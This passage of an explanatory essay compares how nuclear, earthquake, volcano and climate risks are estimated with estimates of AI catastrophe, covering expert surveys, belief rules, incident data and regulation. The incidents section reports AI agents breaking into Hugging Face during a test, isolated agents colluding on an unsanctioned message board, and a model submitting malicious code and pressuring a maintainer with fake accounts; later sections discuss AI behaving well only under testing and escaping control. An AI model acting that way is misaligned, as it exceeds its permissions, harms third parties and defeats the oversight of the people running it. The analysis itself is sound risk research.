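|---|---|---|---|
| They don't know | Either | 32% | 100% |
| There will be no catastrophe | Dempster's | 4.2% | 4.2% |
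| There will be no catastrophe | Yager's | 3% | 32% |

The first row shows why Lohn wants to ask the extra question, since the same two figures lead to a belief of 32% or about 4% depending on what the experts meant. In the other two rows, the answer depends on the analyst's choice of rule, which is less encouraging. Both rules also treat the experts as independent sources of evidence. For experts who are not independent, such as two people who have read the same articles, Lohn recommends a different rule that works more like an average. He acknowledges that the rules can give paradoxical results and that the experts would still be trying to quantify the unknowable.

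A Bayesian would reply that a decision still needs a weighting. Suppose a ticket costs $1.10 and pays $3 if the die shows a star. The ticket is worth 50 cents using belief and $2 using plausibility, and that range doesn't tell you whether to buy it. If you buy it and care only about the average return, you are acting as if the chance of a star is above about 37%.

The chance of rolling a star depends on the unseen sides. If each of them has a star with probability q, the chance is (1 + 3q)/6. With q at 1/3, the ticket is worth $1 and you should refuse it. With q at 1/2, a common way to express ignorance, it is worth $1.25 and you should buy it. Governments face the same choice when they decide how much to spend on AI safety. A rule of always preparing for whatever is plausible does not avoid this choice, because it resolves all the uncertainty in favor of preparing.

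The Bayesian reply is right about decisions, but Lohn's two questions are still useful. Answering them shows how much of a probability comes from evidence and how much from the weighting, and therefore how much a government might gain by learning more before it acts.

### Incidents as near misses

Nuclear regulators learn from near misses by calculating how likely the remaining safeguards were to fail. Jackson and colleagues say that near misses in AI are not well documented, though investigators described several in detail in 2026.

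In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluation group, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune. The UK AI Security Institute reported that, in its own test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer.

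To turn such cases into a rate, an analyst needs to know how many chances there were for something to go wrong, which reactor analysts measure in reactor-years. Nineteen cases in a million tasks would mean a rate a thousand times higher than nineteen in a billion. The list also contains only what the company noticed and chose to publish. Participants in the workshop suggested a neutral body to collect reports, like the one NASA runs for aviation. The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face were communicating with one another, so they should probably count as one event, like the three reactors disabled by one tsunami at Fukushima.

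The larger obstacle is that nobody has an agreed list of the remaining steps in the event tree, from the Hugging Face attack to people permanently losing control of AI, let alone a failure rate for each step. After the Browns Ferry fire, by contrast, engineers could list what else had to fail before the fuel melted, even though they disagreed about the odds.

AI researchers can rerun the same scenario many times, an advantage over reactor engineers, who can't repeat the same fire. The UK institute reran its scenario with changes and found that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. Researchers can use such trials to measure how often a particular system misbehaves in a particular setting and how often a monitor catches it. Combined with a count of ordinary use, the results could support estimates for break-ins and evaded safeguards. They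 would provide evidence about only the first few steps toward human extinction.

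## What separates these fields from machine learning

Reactor engineers and seismologists publish probabilities of disasters. Many machine-learning researchers will give a probability when asked, although they have a reputation for declining to.

The largest survey to ask for such a probability took place in October 2023 and is reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). The team wrote to people who had published the year before at five leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. They offered $50 for a reply and got 2,778 replies from 18,459 working addresses, a response rate of 15%. Nearly all respondents estimated how good or bad it would be for humanity if machines came to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Most also answered one of three randomly assigned questions about extinction. The last column below comes from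 the 2025 journal version by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues.

| Event | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as extinction, if such machines exist | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| AI advances cause this within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
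| Human inability to control AI causes this | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |

About 1,000 published AI researchers therefore gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, but their answers were inconsistent. Those asked about extinction from losing control of AI gave higher figures on average than those asked about extinction from AI advances in general, even though the first is only one way the second could happen. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time.

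The wording mattered more on other questions. Some people named the year by which machines would have an even chance of outperforming humans at everything, and their combined answer was 17 years away. Others gave probabilities for fixed years, and their answers put the same event 34 years away. In a separate study, college graduates' estimates of the risk from AI changed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how researchers asked, and were much lower when the question included the odds of some other unlikely events. Grace and colleagues think AI researchers' training with numbers may protect them from such a large effect, but they included no such examples in their own extinction questions.

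The answers also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an audience at Harvard that answered an adapted version of the question about AI advances. Before the event, the audience's average was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' average. The gap has several possible causes, because the audience had chosen to attend a talk about the risk, picked from ranges instead of writing in a number, and answered more than two years later than the researchers.

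A 15% response rate would also distort the results if worried people were more likely to reply. Grace and colleagues kept their invitation vague for this reason, and found that most groups replied at similar rates. That makes bias between groups less of a concern, but we still don't know what the other 85% think about extinction.

### A larger survey without probabilities

In mid-2024 O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues wrote to 99,516 people who had published AI papers and deliberately asked for no probabilities. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026) reports a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. About 5.3% finished it, and the team analysed 4,260 replies.

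O'Donovan and colleagues argue that asking researchers for forecasts treats them as if they had privileged access to the future, and masks how uncertain and divided they are. This complaint is fair when a headline gives only the median, but less fair to the earlier survey, because Grace and colleagues also published the spread. On the question about AI advances, the middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points.

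When O'Donovan's team asked people to name the one thing about AI that worried them most, only 3.4% mentioned existential risk, compared with 10.6% who mentioned malicious use and 8.8% who mentioned misinformation. These results are compatible with a median estimate of 5% for extinction, because someone can think AI has a one-in-twenty chance of ending humanity and still worry more about misinformation, which is already here.

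Researchers also take positions on policy without giving odds. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. In 2023, 35% told Grace's team that slower progress would make them most optimistic about the future. The two questions are too different to show whether opinion has changed.

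Answering a survey is much easier than publishing an estimate and defending it. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads an AI safety team at Anthropic, wrote that in his own view the odds of human extinction within a decade were above 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Rasmussen's team published its workings, so reviewers could find fault with particular steps, which critics can't do with a bare figure. The published risk models for AI do include their workings, but they mostly cover misuse by criminals.

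### Physics, small events and measured parts

One explanation for why the other fields got further is that they study known physical processes. Narayanan and Kapoor exempt asteroids from their criticism for this reason. Touzet and colleagues add that AI developers lack a "first-principles blueprint" of their own systems. A developer chooses a training procedure, which adjusts billions of internal numbers until the system performs well. Nobody designs the resulting mechanisms, so there is no design from which to predict their behavior.

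But a reactor accident is only partly a physical process, because it also depends on what the operators do, as it did at Three Mile Island. A plausible physical theory can also be false, as the one behind the Japanese earthquake map turned out to be.

Physics helped these fields most by limiting what could happen. A reactor can't release most of its radioactivity unless the fuel melts, however the accident starts, and the strength of rock limits how hard the ground can shake. Jackson and colleagues similarly say that engineers in nuclear power and aerospace can specify and bound the ways a system fails. Nobody can yet do this for a general-purpose AI that works in open-ended surroundings and whose mistakes may look like correct answers.

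Another possible difference is that some fields can count small events and extrapolate to large ones. Seismologists have a well-tested law for this, though it doesn't give the largest earthquake a region can have. Volcanologists are less sure that the biggest eruptions follow the same pattern as smaller ones. Rasmussen's team couldn't extrapolate this way because commercial reactors of the type it studied had never had even a small meltdown.

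The team worked instead from measured failure rates for parts. Seismologists cannot divide a fault into components and look up how often each one breaks. Climate scientists can measure some of the feedbacks that add up to climate sensitivity, but they needed evidence from the ice age to rule out the highest values.

A field can therefore do without any one of these advantages. Reactor engineers, seismologists and climate scientists all have some evidence, short of the catastrophe itself, that most specialists accept as relevant to its probability. A pump's failure rate, for example, is relevant to the probability of a meltdown whatever an engineer thinks of nuclear power. AI researchers have possible evidence of this kind, since they can measure how often an AI agent completes one step of a cyberattack and count how often agents have escaped their restrictions. But they disagree about whether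 these events are early stages of a catastrophe, and they have no accepted method for working out how such events would combine to cause one.

### Definitions and systems that adapt

People who discuss AI catastrophe often mean different things by it. Axios calls "doom" a catch-all for several paths, from terrorists with AI-designed weapons to machines that escape control. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which could describe many outcomes. Even the survey questions combined extinction with severe disempowerment, a very different outcome in which people survive.

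Machine learning's lack of an agreed definition of catastrophe is probably the easiest difference to remove. Nuclear regulators settled on core damage as an event whose probability they could estimate, even though it is only a stage on the way to public harm. Climate scientists agreed to define sensitivity by an imaginary experiment. Where they have not agreed on a definition, as with the collapse of the Atlantic circulation, their results are also hard to compare.

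A system that can respond to the people assessing it is harder to deal with. An AI might learn to recognise a test and behave differently during it, which a geological fault can't do. The researchers in Grace's survey expected AI to be hard to predict even without deliberate deception. About 82% thought it likely or very likely that at least some leading systems in 2043 would find unexpected ways to achieve their goals, and 69% thought the same of some systems frequently surprising people. About 61% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that users in 2028 would be able to learn the true reasons for a typical system's choices.

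The older fields never really solved this problem. Rasmussen's team left sabotage out of its total, and climate scientists estimate warming separately for each level of emissions. AI researchers can similarly estimate the chance of an accident, assuming a system behaves in use as it did in testing. Such an estimate would be useful for ordinary malfunctions, but it would leave out the possibility that a system behaves well only during testing, which is central to fears of losing control of AI.

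### Demand for numbers and a tradition of making them

Legal rules have sometimes led to estimates that nobody would otherwise have made, as they did for Yucca Mountain and the Swiss nuclear plants. But Cornell developed his earthquake method without any regulator insisting on it, because engineers needed it for design. And in 1957 some experts refused to give odds of a reactor disaster even though the Atomic Energy Commission had asked for them.

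Those refusals also suggest that reactor engineers had no ready-made tradition of risk analysis. At General Electric, nobody had understood both the reactors and the statistics. Machine learning may have a similar gap. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey in which many AI experts were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety. The American regulator adopted a general policy of using probabilistic risk assessment 38 years after the refusals of 1957, so a field's reluctance today is weak evidence about what it will be able to do later.

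The table compares the fields on all seven features. Some of the entries are matters of judgment.

| Feature | Reactors | Earthquakes | Volcanoes | Climate sensitivity | AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known physical process | Yes, plus operators | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| Smaller events that scale up | Near misses | Yes | Disputed for the largest | Past climates instead | Disputed |
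| Parts with measured rates | Yes | No | No | Some feedbacks | Some single steps |
| Agreed definition | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Doesn't adapt to assessors | Yes, if no sabotage | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Regulator requires a number | For some decisions | For some nuclear sites | For Yucca Mountain | No | No |
| Tradition of risk analysis | Since the 1970s | Since the 1960s | Since the 1990s | Since the 1990s | Just beginning |

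### When quiet years fit both theories

One argument implies that AI researchers could work on their estimates for centuries without agreeing. An online essay, *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, accepts that people can assign a probability to anything. Its claim is that some probabilities are "canonical", meaning that every reasonable scientific framework leads to about the same figure once the evidence is in, while the probability of an AI catastrophe is not. The argument runs as follows:

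1. A framework makes some futures simple to describe and others complicated, and people tend to give simpler theories a higher starting probability.
2. By Bayes' rule, evidence changes the odds between two theories only if one of them made that evidence more likely than the other did.
3. A theory on which AI is safe predicts that nothing terrible has happened so far. A theory on which AI will eventually kill everyone predicts the same.
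4. Quiet years therefore leave the odds where they started, and the final probability mostly reflects the framework.

The essay uses two writers on AI to illustrate how people with different frameworks find different futures natural. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has compared building superintelligent AI to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone alive today will die anyway. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI will destroy humanity, replied with a parable about a cult that welcomes an incoming asteroid.

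The essay measures a theory's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that expresses it. Each extra binary digit, or bit, halves the theory's starting probability. Two people with the same evidence and the same rules can therefore reach different answers if they use different frameworks to express the theories. Suppose dangerous theories give a 90% chance of catastrophe and safe ones give 1%. If one person's framework expresses the dangerous theories in five fewer bits, those theories are 32 times as likely as the safe ones, and the overall chance of catastrophe is 87%. If the other's expresses the safe theories in five fewer bits, the chance is about 4%.

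Including moderate theories doesn't necessarily bring the two figures together, because a change of framework can make a whole group of dangerous theories simpler at once. The length of the program needed to translate one framework into the other limits how far the figures can differ. The essay concludes that the evidence leaves a wide range of probabilities open, but it rejects the idea that any number is as good as another.

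The reactor record shows that the third step is not generally true. The first 200 reactor-years without a meltdown made a meltdown rate of 1 in 20,000 reactor-years about 20 times more likely relative to a rate of 1 in 67. The essay says that even a thousand years of safe AI would not settle the matter, but that depends on how much yearly risk the dangerous theory assigns to AI. If AI had a 1% chance of destroying humanity every year, the chance of surviving a thousand years would be about 1 in 23,000.

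The step does hold for theories in which the danger begins only when AI becomes powerful enough. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, expects people to lose control permanently if they build superintelligence without better ways to keep it in line, as Axios reports. Years without a catastrophe before anyone builds superintelligence don't count against that view at all.

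Seismologists made up for short records with other evidence, such as precarious rocks and signs of ancient tsunamis. Reactor analysts similarly used the failure rates of valves and pumps. These cases suggest that evidence other than the catastrophe itself can settle a dispute between theories, though people may still need to agree on how that evidence bears on the catastrophe. Without that agreement, the estimate depends on the choice of framework, as it did for Japan's earthquake map.

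Estimates also depend on the chosen framework to varying degrees. Climate scientists have far more evidence than AI researchers, but the top of their likely range for climate sensitivity still depends partly on their starting probabilities.

### Evidence that pushes people apart

New evidence about AI may even widen the disagreement. In the essay's example, a company releases a model that finds many unknown security flaws in software. People who use Yudkowsky's framework conclude that AI is becoming more capable faster than anyone is learning to control it, and raise their estimate of the risk. People who use the other framework see a warning that will prompt governments to act in time, and lower theirs. The essay shows that the two groups may never converge if half or more of the evidence moves their estimates in opposite directions.

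As a remedy, it proposes that rivals agree in advance on an event that must come before the catastrophe, and on how each would change their estimate if it happened. One example is an AI system that illegally acquires $100 million of computing power on its own. If such events should become common under the theory that AI is dangerous and stay rare under the theory that it is safe, then their absence is also evidence.

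American nuclear regulators use event trees to analyse near misses. Analysts who disagree about nuclear power can still agree that losing two safeguards out of three is worse than losing one. AI researchers would have to agree on at least part of such a tree before they could analyse near misses this way. That seems easier than agreeing on a probability of extinction, since each side would only have to say what its own theory predicts.

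The essay also raises a problem with defining an existential catastrophe as the permanent loss of humanity's potential, as some writers do. Nobody could confirm such a loss by watching events for any finite time, because people might recover later. Any practical test has to stop at some date and will misclassify some futures. The essay proves that reducing these errors requires ever more detailed definitions, which will differ between frameworks. That is a good reason to avoid the definition in a forecast, but the objection has much less force against human extinction by 2100, which is a definite event with a date.

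### What the field rewards

Perhaps machine-learning researchers publish few defended estimates because their careers don't depend on it. The best evidence on this is indirect. A central problem of AI safety, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell describes it, is that an advanced AI may give people exactly what they ask for and not what they want. In Grace's survey, 54% of respondents called this problem "very important" or among the most important in the field, about 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI, and 70% wanted society to give safety research higher priority. But respondents generally did not think it more valuable to work on this problem today than on other problems.

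This pattern could result from conferences rewarding other work, or from researchers thinking the problem is important but too early to solve. The answers concern safety research in general, and someone could value that highly while thinking that estimating the probability of extinction is a waste of time.

People who specialise in AI safety may instead have an incentive to give high probabilities. O'Donovan and colleagues say that this community has put existential and speculative risks ahead of more immediate ones, citing *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a 2024 study by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that giving a high probability of doom has become a way to show commitment to the cause. They also point out that people who already worry about extinction may be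 more likely to take up forecasting, and that few participants in the 2022 tournament changed their minds even though they could earn money by persuading others.

These are reasons to be cautious about the average estimate, but they don't show that it is too high. Researchers whose salaries depend on building AI have a motive to give low figures. The sponsors of the first reactor study had hoped for reassurance, and outsiders could judge from its published workings how much that hope had affected the result.

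Narayanan and Kapoor offer a more technical reason to expect exaggeration. Under a common scoring rule, a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens gets an infinite penalty. They argue that an unsure forecaster will therefore choose a figure near the high end of the plausible range. That is true, but it isn't necessarily a bias. If someone thinks the right probability is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million, the average is about 0.5%, which is half the higher figure but about 5,000 times the lower one. The mean of an earthquake logic tree is high for the same reason.

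Publishing a figure can also draw criticism. Axios reports that people widely treated Hubinger's post either as a communications blunder or as an attempt to market Anthropic through fear, weeks before the company was due to sell shares to the public. By contrast, an engineer who calculates a reactor's core damage frequency usually sends it to a regulator that has asked for such figures and has staff to check them.

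### What the law asks for

Three sets of rules and promises call on developers of the most advanced AI to assess the risk of large-scale harm: the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 law, and the commitments that 16 developers signed in connection with a 2024 summit in Seoul. Jackson and colleagues found in September 2026 that all three largely leave the methods undefined. A developer can therefore apparently comply without stating the probability of a catastrophe.

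The European Union comes closest to asking for a number. The code of practice that accompanies the AI Act calls for signatories to model and estimate systemic risks using "state of the art" methods. But the code doesn't define that phrase, and Jackson and colleagues say specialists have not agreed on the best methods. Touzet and colleagues say the estimates companies publish are mostly measurements of what their models can do, with no figure for how likely harm is or how bad it would be.

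Touzet and colleagues compared the rules in nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. The more mature industries often have to model their risks. Banking regulators, for example, require banks to estimate theirs. All five industries also have fixed requirements that apply whatever the calculated odds, such as the layers of protection around a reactor. Touzet and colleagues want AI rules to include both, but they admit that firm guarantees are difficult when nobody can reliably inspect a system's reasoning.

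A law requiring a probability now would produce one, but the number might be as useless as the figures the Atomic Energy Commission paid for in the 1960s. At this stage, a legal duty to show how an estimate was calculated, with ranges and the evidence for each step, would be more useful than a duty to produce a single number.
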